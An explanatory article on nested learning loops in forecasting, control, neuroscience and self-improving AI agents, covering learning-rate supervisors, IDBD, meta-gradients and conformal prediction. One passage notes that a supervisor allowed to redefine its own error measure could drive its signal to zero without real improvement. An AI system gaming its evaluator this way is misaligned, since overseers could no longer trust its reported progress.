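# Nested supervisory learning loops in AI agents and their stability

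## Learners, supervisors and the feedback between them

A learning system can contain more than one process that learns. In the simplest nested system, one process learns a task from its mistakes, and a second monitors that learning and adjusts it, for example by speeding it up or discarding something learned wrongly. Further processes can be added above the second. Engineers have built such systems since the middle of the twentieth century for uses such as aircraft controls and sales forecasts, and AI researchers now build them into software agents that rewrite parts of themselves. In all of these systems, the corrections each process makes change the evidence the other relies on, so the two together can fail in ways that neither would alone.

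A wholesaler might use a program to forecast weekly demand for one product. Every week the program compares its last forecast with the orders that came in, and moves the next forecast part of the way towards them. Forecasters call this exponential smoothing, and the fraction of the way is the learning rate. Suppose orders have hovered around 100 cases, the learning rate is a tenth, and a large new customer raises demand to 150. The forecast is 50 cases short, then 45, and after seven corrections the program has closed only about half the gap. With a learning rate of a half, the forecast would be within seven cases of demand after three corrections. But in ordinary weeks that rate would make the forecast follow temporary rises and falls in orders, so no single rate suits both situations.

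Trigg and Leach (1967), in *Exponential Smoothing with an Adaptive Response Rate*, proposed letting a second process set the response rate. This process computes a tracking signal, which measures how far recent errors lean to one side. The rate stays low when the errors cancel out, as noise would, and rises when they keep falling on the same side, which means the forecast is biased. Trigg and Leach showed that this system reacts much faster to a sudden step in demand and can still filter out random noise.

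The second process reads the forecaster's errors and adjusts its learning rate, but never changes a forecast directly. The adjustment affects the tracking signal a week later, because the new rate changes the forecast and therefore the error that enters the signal. The errors thus reflect both the market and the second process's own last adjustment. If it has set the rate too high, the forecast follows noise and the errors grow, and nobody could tell from their size alone whether the market had become more volatile. Unlike other signals, the tracking signal should cope with this case, because the errors fall on both sides of zero and bring the rate back down.

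The base learner is the lowest process, which changes its parameters, prompt or program in response to task feedback. A supervisor is a process that observes how another process learns and adjusts that learning. The base learner is at level 0, its supervisor is at level 1, and the highest level, however many there are, has no supervisor. If the wholesaler added a program that tuned how quickly the tracking signal discounts old errors, that program would be at level 2.

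### What a supervisor can change

The learning rate is the obvious thing to adjust. A supervisor can reach a learner in other ways too, and the wholesaler could use any of these:

- the learning rate, as Trigg and Leach do;
- the weight of each experience, so that a week with a transport strike counts for little;
- the stated confidence, for instance by widening a forecast range that actual orders keep escaping;
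- the target, meaning the figure that the learner treats as the right answer (when stock runs out, sales understate demand, and the supervisor can substitute an estimate of what customers would have bought);
- the acceptance of an update, by trying a revised forecasting program on past months and keeping the old one if the revision does worse.

Supervision differs from a hierarchy in which the upper level only sets goals, though the two are easily confused. If head office tells the program to forecast a different product, or to forecast by the month, it changes the task but not how the program learns. The distinction is less clear when the upper level chooses tasks based on the learner's progress, as a teacher chooses exercises. This is supervision, because the upper level is monitoring the learning and deciding what experience the learner gets.

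A judge that scores outputs is part of a supervisor only when some process uses the scores to alter how learning proceeds, for example by rejecting an update. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "evaluator" for any mechanism that turns a piece of work into a quality signal, such as a proof checker, a set of software tests, a language model prompted to grade, or a human rater. It calls evaluators with a guarantee of soundness "verifiers", and learned or prompted evaluators without one "judges". An accountant who grades the year's forecasts and files the grades is an evaluator, but the filed grades don't change how the forecaster learns. Even if the forecaster trains on the grades, they are only task feedback, which belongs to level 0.

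All these adjustments aim at well-calibrated learning, which involves speed, confidence and trust in feedback. The forecaster should adapt quickly when demand has really shifted and slowly when it has not. If it gives a range that should hold orders nine weeks in ten, orders should fall inside that range about that often. It should also give little weight to a sales figure from a week when the wholesaler's shelves were empty, because that figure is poor evidence of demand. A learner can manage any one of these and fail at the others. A forecaster may adapt at the right pace but state ranges that are far too narrow, or do everything correctly with figures it should not have relied on. Language models have their own version of the confidence problem. Chen and colleagues describe work that maps where the probability a model assigns to its own text is a usable guide to whether the text is correct,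 and where it is not.

### When a loop settles and when it swings

A supervisor with the right aim can still make things worse by correcting too hard or too late. A shower shows how.

The bather feels the water, turns the handle and feels again, and leaves the handle where it is once the temperature is right. That is a fixed point, a state that the process leaves unchanged. Suppose someone then opens a tap elsewhere in the house and the water runs ten degrees too cold. If each turn of the handle corrects half the error, the water is five degrees too cold after one turn and two and a half after the next, and it returns to the right temperature without overshooting. If each turn corrects one and a half times the error, the water goes five degrees too hot, then two and a half too cold, and the swings keep shrinking, which is a damped oscillation. If each turn corrects exactly twice the error,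 the water alternates between ten degrees too cold and ten too hot indefinitely, which is a sustained oscillation. With larger corrections, the swings grow until the handle hits its stop.

Loop gain is the size of the correction made for each unit of error. Delay can cause swings like those from too high a gain, even when each correction matches the error. Suppose a bather adjusting a shower corrects the full error each time. This would work in one move if the effect were immediate, but the water takes time to travel up the pipe, so each correction arrives one look late. The bather feels water ten degrees too cold and turns the handle up by ten. At the next look the water is still cold, so the bather turns it up by ten again. The first turn then brings the water to the right temperature, and the second makes it ten degrees too hot. The bather turns the handle down by ten, feels no change,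 turns it down by ten again, and two looks later the water is too cold again. The swings continue indefinitely, although no turn is larger than the error the bather feels.

Stability means that small disturbances stay small. Asymptotic stability is a stronger property, which also requires them to die away. Neither property implies good performance. For example, a forecaster with a learning rate of zero stays at a fixed point however the market changes.

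*Response-Variance Tradeoffs in Adaptive Forecasting* (1973) worked out which settings make an exponential smoothing system oscillate, and found that settings in common use were among them. This result applies to a forecasting system without a supervisor. A supervisor adds another loop with its own gain and delay. The delay tends to be long because the effect of a new learning rate shows only after the forecaster has used it for a while.

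### Three origins of the idea

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the first careful description of the two-loop arrangement. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) wanted to explain how a kitten that at first behaves chaotically towards a fire comes to behave sensibly without anyone rearranging its nervous system. He proposed what he called an ultrastable system, which has two feedback loops. The first runs between the animal and its surroundings. The second, in the 1960 definition reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System*, works "intermittently and at a much slower order of speed". It changes the parameters that determine how the first loop reacts, but only when certain variables pass their limits.

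Ashby built one, the homeostat. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet, and each unit sent the others a current that grew with its magnet's deviation, so every magnet's movement affected the rest. Depending on how the connections were set, the magnets either all came to rest in the centre or swung away from it. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees off centre, a relay closed and a stepping switch moved to the next of its 25 positions. Each position gave the connections new values, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The four switches together had 390,625 combinations, and the stepping continued until one of them brought the magnets back to the centre. In one trial with a single unit, the operator reversed a connection by hand and the magnet swung away, but the first new setting brought it back. After another reversal, three settings failed before the fourth worked.

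Ashby compared this with an aircraft's automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, an ordinary autopilot increases every roll and never corrects the error. The homeostat would continue the error only until the growing roll triggered a new setting. That is an advantage, but the search is blind because the switches change without any information about which direction would help, and an aircraft would have to survive the wrong settings that came up first. The setting it finds also depends on the conditions during the search. Ashby once joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together. The machine found a stable setting, but became unstable again when the operator removed the fibre.

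Ashby's reason for having two loops, as Di Paolo (2006) presents it in lecture slides, is that many organisms face frequent small disturbances and occasional lasting changes in conditions. The fast loop absorbs the small disturbances, and only a lasting change calls for a different way of reacting.

Control engineers arrived at a similar design through work on aircraft, because an autopilot with constant settings suits only some flight conditions. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Drenick and Shahbender in 1957 defined an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. A year later Whitaker and colleagues published what became the MIT rule, which adds an outer loop to an ordinary feedback controller. This loop compares the system's output with a reference output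 and, unlike Ashby's switches, uses the error to choose which way to adjust the controller's parameter so that the error shrinks. Researchers soon found that, like the bather's adjustments, the rule could become unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged well behind the measurement of the error.

In both designs, the lower loop corrects errors and only the upper loop learns. In nested learning, the lower loop learns too, so the upper loop has to adjust something that is itself changing, partly in response to those adjustments.

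A third line of work comes from the study of organisations. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, starts from a thermostat set to hold a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Switching the heat on and off to hold that temperature is single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would be like the thermostat questioning its setting. Infed's article *Chris Argyris* quotes Argyris and Donald Schön as saying that it happens when correcting an error involves changing an organisation's underlying norms, policies and objectives. This is a bigger change than adjusting a learning rate, and the closest equivalent among a supervisor's adjustments is changing the target. However, an error has to prompt the change, so a householder who turns up the thermostat because guests are coming has only set a goal.

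Argyris also saw how a second loop can fail. The managers of a large newspaper, who were locked in rivalry with one another, insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would fix the rivalry. A year after they got both, some errors were gone, but the new system hid the harder ones. He wrote that quality-control departments develop the same troubles as the departments they check, and asked how they could then monitor others. These are a consultant's observations, and they provide a useful vocabulary and a warning but much less measurement. According to infed's article, Argyris and his associates did most of the research on his models themselves.

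### Self-improving language-model agents

Agents built on large language models can be described in the same way. Chen and colleagues define an agent as a system that pursues a goal by observing, acting and repeating until it meets a stopping condition. The model runs inside a harness of instructions, tools, memory and the code that connects them, and the agent can often edit this harness. A self-improving agent helps produce a better version of itself or its outputs, where an evaluator defines "better".

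*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes revising a single output from making lasting changes to the model or the harness. In this report, only the lasting changes count as learning. For example, an agent that fixes a bug in its draft program has learned something only if it also makes a lasting change, such as adding a line to its standing instructions to avoid similar bugs.

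The base learner rewrites the agent's instructions, weights or code based on task results, and the supervisor tests each rewrite and decides whether to keep it. Liu and colleagues call both together the Improver, which proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. Separating the two roles makes the loop easier to see. An accepted rewrite changes how the agent goes about its next tasks, and the next test measures the results of those tasks. Liu and colleagues use the term recursive self-improvement for the case where the Improver itself also changes, and they warn that an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving.

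How well self-improvement works depends heavily on the evaluator. Chen and colleagues found that training on self-generated material works when the answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades otherwise. They rank evaluators from formal verifiers down to a model's assessment of itself, and report that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked evaluators. They also cite an older finding by Huang and colleagues that, without outside feedback, language models largely failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Later work qualifies this slightly, since rechecking an answer against explicit constraints still has some value. For the most advanced systems, those inside the leading laboratories, the survey relies solely on what the laboratories publish.

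Nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues collected improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, usually with people auditing the outcomes. They contrast this with open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria it is judged by. The wholesaler's equivalent would be a supervisor allowed to redefine forecasting error, which could bring its tracking signal to zero without improving any forecast.

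## Setting how fast a learner should learn

A supervisor can correct a learning rate only if the right rate is defined. That rate has an exact definition when the learner tracks a drifting quantity through noisy observations.

### The right rate for a drifting quantity

Suppose that underlying demand for the wholesaler's product moves each week by a random amount with variance Q, and that the orders equal this underlying demand plus random noise with variance R. The right learning rate depends only on the ratio L = Q/R. To find it, measure every variance in units of R, so that the noise has variance 1 and the drift has variance L. Let P be the variance of the gap between the forecast and underlying demand just before the week's orders arrive. The forecast error then has variance P + 1, and the best fraction of the error to correct is the share that comes from the gap:

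K = P / (P + 1)

Correcting by this fraction reduces the variance of the gap to (1 − K)P, which works out to K, and the next week's drift adds L. Once the process has settled, the gap has the same variance every week, so P = K + L. Substituting this into the first equation gives K² + LK − L = 0, and the positive solution is

K = (√(L² + 4L) − L) / 2

This is the steady gain of the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula and credits it to a 1981 report by the computer scientist Richard Sutton.

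If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 cases and the drift has a standard deviation of 2, L is 4/400, or 0.01, and K is about 0.095, close to the rate of 0.1 that suited the wholesaler's ordinary weeks. If the drift also has a standard deviation of 20 cases, L is 1 and K is about 0.618. Raising the drift variance a hundredfold therefore raises the appropriate rate only about 6.5 times.

A forecaster that cannot tell which market it is in adds less error by learning too fast than by learning too slowly. In the calm market, the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) rises from 21 cases at the right rate to 24 at a rate of 0.618, which is too fast. In the fast market, it rises from 32 cases at the right rate to 51 at a rate of 0.095, which is too slow.

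### What the errors reveal

A supervisor usually doesn't know L, but it can see the forecaster's errors. Consider what a correction at rate k leaves behind. A share 1 − k of the old gap remains, which makes the next error resemble the last one. The correction has also copied a share k of the old noise into the forecast, which pushes the next error the other way. The correlation between successive errors shows which effect is larger:

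correlation = (L(1 − k) − k²) / (L + 2k)

The correlation between successive errors is positive when the learning rate k is too low and negative when it is too high. Setting the correlation to zero gives the same quadratic equation as before, so successive errors are uncorrelated exactly when k = K.

The size of the errors cannot replace this test, because it can be the same whether the rate is too low or too high. With L at 0.01, a rate of 0.02 is much too low and a rate of 0.4 is much too high, but both give a mean squared error of about 1.26 times the noise variance. The correlation is +0.19 at the lower rate and −0.19 at the higher one, so a supervisor can use its sign to tell them apart.

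Determining the sign of the correlation reliably takes time. Even if n errors are uncorrelated, their measured correlation will typically differ from zero by around 1/√n, so a value of 0.19 is two standard errors from zero only after about 110 weeks. The test also assumes that demand drifts at random. If demand has a seasonal pattern that the forecaster cannot represent, errors will be mostly positive or mostly negative for months, and the supervisor will keep raising the learning rate even though the rate isn't causing the errors.

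### Sutton's rule

Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, gave an algorithm that applies this test a little at a time, with no need to store past errors. It is called IDBD, for Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta, and it supervises a learner whose prediction is a weighted sum of inputs. Every weight w has its own learning rate α. With x for the weight's input and y for the observed outcome, each new observation triggers five steps:

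1. δ = y − prediction. This is the ordinary error.
2. β ← β + θδxh. Here β is the logarithm of the learning rate, h is a fading record of recent changes to the weight, and θ sets how fast the supervisor itself learns. If the latest error calls for a change in the same direction as the recent ones, β rises. If it calls for the opposite, β falls.
3. α = e^β. Working with the logarithm keeps the rate positive and lets it change by proportions.
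4. w ← w + αδx. The base learner makes its correction at the new rate.
5. h ← h × max(0, 1 − αx²) + αδx. The record fades and takes in the latest change.

The rule works because the record h also estimates how much the present weight would differ if β had been slightly higher all along. With several inputs, the estimate is only approximate, because IDBD ignores the effect of one weight's learning rate on the other weights. The product of h and δx indicates whether a higher rate would have reduced the present error, and step 2 adjusts β accordingly. In *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning*, Kearney, Veeriah and colleagues (2019) likewise interpret a negative correlation as a sign that earlier updates overshot.

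The wholesaler's forecast is the simplest case, with a single weight and an input that always equals 1. If demand jumps from 100 cases to 150, with a starting rate of 0.1 and θ at 0.001, the first error is 50 cases and does not change the rate, because h is still zero. The second error is 45 cases in the same direction, and the rate rises to 0.125. By the fifth correction the rate is 0.48 and the forecast has reached 138, whereas a constant rate of 0.1 would have brought it to 120. Without noise, the rate levels off at about 0.67, far too high for ordinary weeks. Ordinary noise then brings it down, as it would with Trigg and Leach's tracking signal. But IDBD's adjustment depends on an error multiplied by a record of past errors, so errors a tenth as large change β only a hundredth as much.

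This makes θ hard to choose. Degris and colleagues tested IDBD on a task with 20 inputs, where 15 of the true weights are always zero and the other five are +1 or −1. One of the five switches sign every 20 observations. IDBD gave the constant weights rates near zero and the switching weights high rates, as a good supervisor should, and performed as well as a version of the learner that had been told in advance which weights were constant. But when the experimenters changed the size of the switching weights to 0.1 or 10, the best value of θ shifted by five orders of magnitude, while the best rate for a learner without a supervisor did not change. IDBD thus replaces a setting that depends on the drift with one that depends on the units of measurement, and a designer could reasonably want another supervisor to set θ.

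The rate α itself also has a limit. If αx² is above 1, a correction moves the prediction past the outcome just observed, and *Learning to Accelerate by the Methods of Step-size Planning* (2022) stresses that IDBD's rates need to stay below that limit. When they do not, the floor at zero in step 5 discards the old record. IDBD's approach extends well beyond linear prediction. *MetaOptimize* (2024) derives IDBD, with some approximations, as a special case of a framework for tuning learning rates and other settings during training.

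### When noise looks like change

Forecast errors grow when underlying demand starts to drift faster, and also when only the noise increases. The forecaster should learn faster in the first case and more slowly in the second, so a supervisor that reacts only to the size of the errors will change the learning rate in the wrong direction in one of them.

RMSProp, a popular method for training neural networks, can change its learning rate in the wrong direction. It divides each step by a running average of the size of recent gradients (the signals that determine which way each weight moves), so its rate falls when errors grow. Degris and colleagues tested it on tracking a single drifting quantity, with noise of variance 1 and a drift whose standard deviation changed every 50,000 steps to a random value between 0 and 3. The best rate for this task rises with the drift, from 0 to about 0.91. IDBD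 followed it closely, but RMSProp lowered its rate when the drift sped up and raised it when the drift slowed down. The better-known Adam normalises in the same way, and on the 20-input task both RMSProp and Adam did slightly worse than a constant rate.

In fairness, these methods were not designed for tracking. Normalising keeps steps to a manageable size, which is why Degris and colleagues suggest combining it with IDBD. But when used to supervise learning speed, both methods measure something about the learner without measuring whether it learns too fast or too slowly.

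Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, studied the problem in people and animals. They call the variance of the drift "volatility" and the variance of the noise "stochasticity", and they simulated all four combinations of a low and a high value of each. The formula for K gives the right rate in each case:

| Drift variance | Noise variance | Right learning rate | Mean squared error at that rate |
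|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.33 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.50 | 6.0 |

Starting from the first row, tripling either variance alone makes the errors larger, but tripling one raises the right learning rate and tripling the other lowers it. Tripling both triples the squared errors but leaves the right rate unchanged.

People seem to adjust their learning rate to drift. Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, asked 18 people to choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75 per cent of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, one colour was correct 80 per cent of the time, but which colour this was switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants did the volatile phase first.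 Participants' choices showed a higher learning rate in the volatile phase, regardless of the order.

The experimenters compared the participants with an ideal statistical learner that tracks three quantities: the chance that blue is correct, how fast that chance changes, and how much that speed itself is likely to vary. These correspond roughly to a base learner, a supervisor and a level 2. In the supplementary results of Behrens and colleagues, the ideal learner predicted 87 per cent of choices without a fitted learning rate. A model with one fitted rate per person predicted 85 per cent, and one with a separate rate for each phase predicted 86 per cent. The ideal learner did only slightly better, but it had fewer parameters to fit.

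The finding may depend on how the analyst estimates the rates. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* (2025) used models that yield a learning rate for every trial and averaged these rates over the stable and volatile blocks. It found no significant difference between the two averages and suggests the blocks' unequal lengths as one possible reason.

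The experiment also could not show whether people separate drift from noise, because it did not vary the noise independently. Models built for such tasks shared this limitation. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (Piray and Daw, 2020) places a second error-correcting rule above the Kalman filter to learn the volatility, but assumes the noise is known. Such a supervisor treats any extra noise as drift and raises the learning rate when it should lower it. Yet in separate experiments by Nassar and colleagues, which Piray and Daw review, people lowered their learning rates when the noise increased.

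Their 2021 model estimates both variances together, which is possible because drift makes successive outcomes more alike and noise makes them less alike. When they disabled only the noise estimate, the model learned faster as noise increased. When they disabled only the drift estimate, it learned more slowly as drift increased, as did RMSProp. Disabling half of the supervisor therefore reversed an adjustment instead of just removing it, because the model attributed the unexplained errors to the source of variance it could still estimate.

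Holland and Gallagher found a parallel in rats. Healthy rats learned faster after a sudden change in which signals predicted food. Rats with damage to part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning what predicts reward or harm, learned more slowly after the change than rats with the same damage that had experienced no change. If the damage had simply removed the ability to adjust, the two damaged groups would have learned at the same rate. Piray and Daw explain the reversal as the loss of an estimate of drift, and they suggest that anxious people have the opposite fault, mistaking noise for change. The evidence on anxiety is less settled, because some larger studies have found higher learning rates in anxious people but an earlier study by Browning and colleagues found no significant overall difference. All of these explanations come from fitting a model to existing results.

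An artificial supervisor can sometimes set the learning rate without separating errors caused by drift from errors caused by noise. IDBD estimates neither drift nor noise, but it still moves the rate the right way because it uses the direction of errors as well as their size. Separate estimates become useful when the supervisor must also decide how much weight to give a single observation.

### Learning through the learner's updates

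Sutton derived his rule by hand for one simple learner. For a neural network, software can do the equivalent calculation. It runs the base learner for a number of updates, measures the final loss (the error that training tries to reduce), and works backwards through every update to find how that loss would have changed with a slightly different setting. The result is called a meta-gradient. The setting can be a learning rate, the network's starting weights, or the parameters of a second network that computes the updates. Degris and colleagues cite examples of such learned updates from 2016 onwards.

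This kind of supervisor literally assesses learning, because its feedback is how the learner's updates affect later performance. Two difficulties have shaped its history.

A supervisor that looks only a few updates ahead tends to choose too low a learning rate, a problem called short-horizon bias. Consider a learner with two parameters. The first is already correct, but its feedback is noisy, so a single step at rate k adds ½k² to the expected loss. The second is far off and contributes 0.5 to the loss, but its feedback is so weak that a step removes only about 0.01k. A supervisor that looks one step ahead minimises ½k² − 0.01k and chooses a rate of 0.01. Suppose that the first parameter's errors shrink by the fraction k at each step. After 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.01, the expected loss is still about 0.41. At a rate of 0.5 it would be about 0.17, nearly all of it from noise that a lower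 rate at the end would remove. The low rate looks better at every early inspection because noise raises the loss immediately, while progress on the second parameter takes hundreds of steps.

Looking further ahead leads to the second difficulty, exploding gradients. The effect of an early change on the final weights is a product with one factor for each update in between. For a single weight, the factor is 1 − kc, where c is the curvature of the loss, or how sharply its slope changes as the weight moves. If the factors are smaller than 1 in size, the effect shrinks with each update. If they average 1.1 in size, the effect grows nearly 14,000-fold over 100 updates, and the meta-gradient becomes too large and erratic to use. Cutting the calculation short makes the meta-gradient usable again but brings back the short-horizon bias. IDBD's floor at zero prevents the same kind of growth in h, which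 would otherwise occur whenever αx² exceeded 2.

### Discovered learning rules

The most ambitious use of meta-gradients has been in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) treated it as an open question whether a search could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts, such as the value function, an estimate of future reward. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) later reported a learned rule, DiscoRL, that outperformed many human-designed ones.

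An agent in this system outputs its choice of action along with several predictions that have no assigned meaning. A second neural network, the meta-network, receives these predictions and the agent's rewards, and defines the loss that the agent should reduce. The meta-network starts out random, and so does the way agents learn from it. Hundreds of agents train in parallel, each in its own environment, using the same meta-network. The system estimates how well they perform and uses the meta-gradient to adjust the meta-network so that agents trained by it would do better. Over time, some of the predictions became useful, for example by signalling large rewards a moderate time ahead.

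The experimenters discovered the first version, Disco57, using 57 Atari video games, then applied it unchanged to two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They added both collections to the training to produce Disco103, and tested the two rules on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that the rules matched or exceeded the best existing methods on a number of benchmarks, and that more numerous and varied training environments yielded better rules. The rules also worked for agents with far more parameters and data than those used to discover them, which is some evidence against a severe short-horizon bias. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that comparisons between different ways of learning such algorithms were still scarce.

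DiscoRL has a supervisor only during discovery, when a process observes how well agents learn and adjusts the meta-network that sets their targets. After discovery, the meta-network is fixed. It can still vary the targets within a single run in response to an agent's predictions and rewards, but nothing checks whether those changes help. An agent that learns badly in an unfamiliar game will keep learning by the same rule.

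### Levels that differ only in speed

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes levels differently. It treats a model and its training method as a set of learning processes, each with its own objective and stream of data, and ranks them by how often they update, with the most frequently updated at the lowest level. In a standard language model, the attention mechanism recomputes its result for every new piece of text, while the feedforward layers, which hold knowledge from training, do not change after training. *Nested Learning* adds components that update at rates between these extremes.

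A slower process in this ranking is not necessarily a supervisor. Training with momentum, for example, counts as two levels because one process accumulates recent gradients and another uses the total to move the weights, but neither measures how well the other is learning. The same is true of the continuum memory system that Behrouz and colleagues build, a chain of feedforward blocks that update at different rates so that the slow blocks can preserve what the fast ones overwrite. In one test, a model studied two little-known languages, Manchu and Kalamang, in sequence and then translated both into English. A model that relied on its context alone lost most of the gains it had made when it studied each language separately. A version with three added memory levels nearly recovered that performance. This is good evidence that updating at several speeds helps a model retain knowledge, but the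 result does not depend on any level evaluating another.

The full architecture, Hope, comes closer to supervision. It combines the memory chain with a module that sets its own learning rate, and how much it forgets, for each piece of text. The component that produces the learning rate also changes as the model reads. However, it computes the rate from the incoming text, with no record of whether recent updates reduced the error, and it learns from target values that the module itself generates. The outer training process does most of the assessment, by selecting starting values that lead to good predictions, so most of what happens while the model reads is optimisation at another speed rather than supervision.

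At 760 million parameters, Hope averaged 52.3 per cent on a set of language benchmarks, compared with 51.7 for Titans, an earlier design from the same line of work, and 50.1 for a strong version of the standard Transformer. On a harder test, which required finding several items in a text of 16,000 tokens (word fragments), Hope scored 14.8 per cent and Titans 8.2, but an ordinary Transformer scored 61.4. Hope differs from Titans in both the self-adjusting module and the memory chain, so these scores do not show how much the self-set learning rate contributed.

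## Correcting a learner's confidence and its trust in evidence

A forecaster that learns at the right speed can still be wrong about its own accuracy. In the wholesaler's calm market, the typical error is 21 cases even at the best learning rate. If the program states a 90% chance that orders will fall within 20 cases of its forecast, and its errors follow a normal distribution, orders will fall within that range only about two weeks in three. A supervisor can correct the stated confidence without changing the forecast, by comparing it with how often orders fall within the range.

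### Calibration and coverage

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p it states, the event happens in a fraction p of the cases where it states p. If the program gives a 30 per cent chance of selling out in each of forty weeks, the wholesaler should sell out in about twelve of them. A calibrated forecast is not necessarily useful. If the wholesaler sells out one week in ten, a program that states 10 per cent every week is perfectly calibrated but does not help the wholesaler decide when to order more.

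For a range, or interval, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval. An outcome outside it is a miss. The interval should also be as narrow as its target coverage allows.

Conformal prediction sets the width of the interval from past errors. With 99 past errors, the program uses the 90th smallest as the distance from the forecast to each end of the interval. If every ordering of these errors and the next one is equally likely, the next error is equally likely to take any rank among the hundred, so it stays within that distance with a probability of exactly 90 per cent. The errors can have any distribution, but the orderings stop being equally likely when the market changes.

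### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, added a supervisor that keeps correcting the width. It has a target miss rate α, here 0.1, and a working error level a, which starts near the target and then moves. Each week it takes three steps:

1. It sets the interval so that a share 1 − a of the recorded errors would have fitted inside. If a is below 0, the interval is infinite. If a is above 1, the interval is empty.
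2. It observes the orders and sets err to 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.
3. It updates the level: a ← a + g(α − err).

The step size g determines how much the supervisor changes a after each hit or miss. A miss lowers a by 0.9g, which widens the next interval. A hit raises a by 0.1g, which narrows it slightly, so nine hits cancel one miss.

Suppose the market becomes twice as volatile and the typical error rises from 21 cases to 42. An interval of 35 cases either side, which used to miss one week in ten, now misses about four in ten. If the list of past errors is unchanged, a supervisor needs about 66 weeks on average to halve the excess misses with g at 0.005, and about seven weeks with g at 0.05.

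The faster supervisor does worse in a calm market because every chance miss moves the level even though nothing has changed. If the recorded errors describe the market accurately, the level varies around the target with a standard deviation of about √(gα(1 − α)/2), which is 0.015 for the smaller g and 0.047 for the larger. The right distance in the calm market is always 35 cases, but the slow supervisor typically uses 33 to 36 and the fast one 30 to 41. Gibbs and Candès show that, in a simplified model, the best g grows with the square root of the speed at which the ideal level moves, but a forecaster rarely knows that speed.

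### Why the average comes out right

The average miss rate approaches the target whatever the market does, because *a* can never leave the range from −*g* to 1 + *g*. When *a* is below 0, the interval is infinite, so a miss is impossible and *a* must rise. When *a* is above 1, the interval is empty, so a miss is certain and *a* must fall. Each step is smaller than *g*, so *a* cannot pass 0 or 1 by as much as *g* before it turns back.

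Adding up the updates over T weeks gives

final level − a₁ = gT × (α − observed miss rate)

where a₁ is the starting level. The final level cannot be further from a₁ than the far end of the permitted range, so

|observed miss rate − α| ≤ (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + g) / (gT)

With a₁ at 0.1 and T at 500, the limit is 0.36 for a g of 0.005 and 0.038 for a g of 0.05. The first limit guarantees little, since it allows a miss rate as high as 46 per cent, while the second keeps the rate between about 6 and 14 per cent. Both limits describe the worst case. If the level ends only 0.05 away from its start, the miss rate is off by 0.02 with the smaller g and by 0.002 with the larger.

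The proof needs no assumptions about demand, but it covers only the average rate of misses. For this reason, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than that of ordinary conformal prediction. Misses could still cluster in the weeks that matter most.

Gibbs and Candès tested the supervisor on real data with g at 0.005. They predicted the volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. With the supervisor, coverage stayed about as close to 90 per cent as it would have if the misses had been random and independent. Intervals with a fixed level clearly failed on four of the stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. In a reconstruction of the 2020 US election night, with about 3,000 counties reporting from east to west, coverage with a fixed level dropped at each change of time zone, and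 the supervisor prevented these drops. The supervisor still depended on the forecaster for a sensible measure of error. Coverage swung much more widely when Gibbs and Candès measured stock errors in absolute terms instead of relative to the predicted volatility.

### A useless forecaster with correct coverage

A larger g tightens the limit on the average, but a very large g can make the intervals much less useful. Suppose g is 10 and a starts at 0.1. In the first week the program gives an ordinary interval. If the orders fall inside it, a rises to 1.1, the next interval is empty and certain to miss, and a drops to −7.9. Eight infinite intervals then bring it back to 0.1. If the orders fall outside the first interval, a drops to −8.9 and nine infinite intervals bring it back. Either way, the cycle takes ten weeks, contains exactly one miss, and then repeats. Coverage is 90 per cent, but the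 wholesaler learns almost nothing about demand because nine of the ten intervals are empty or infinite.

*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a purer version, which gives the full range of possible outcomes on nine rounds in ten and the empty set on the tenth. Measuring coverage over shorter windows would not expose it, because every ten-round window has exactly one miss. The paper instead requires threshold-calibrated coverage, in which the miss rate must be right among the rounds that used each particular threshold, which determines the width. Both kinds of set then fail, because the full range never misses and the empty set always does.

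The problem also affects milder settings. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) used adaptive conformal inference to forecast Amazon's share price from 2006 to 2014. With g at 0.005, coverage drifted noticeably above and below 90 per cent. With g at 0.1, coverage was very steady, but the supervisor achieved this by frequently returning infinite intervals. Judging the supervisor only by its coverage would have made this look like an improvement.

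### A third level that tunes the step size

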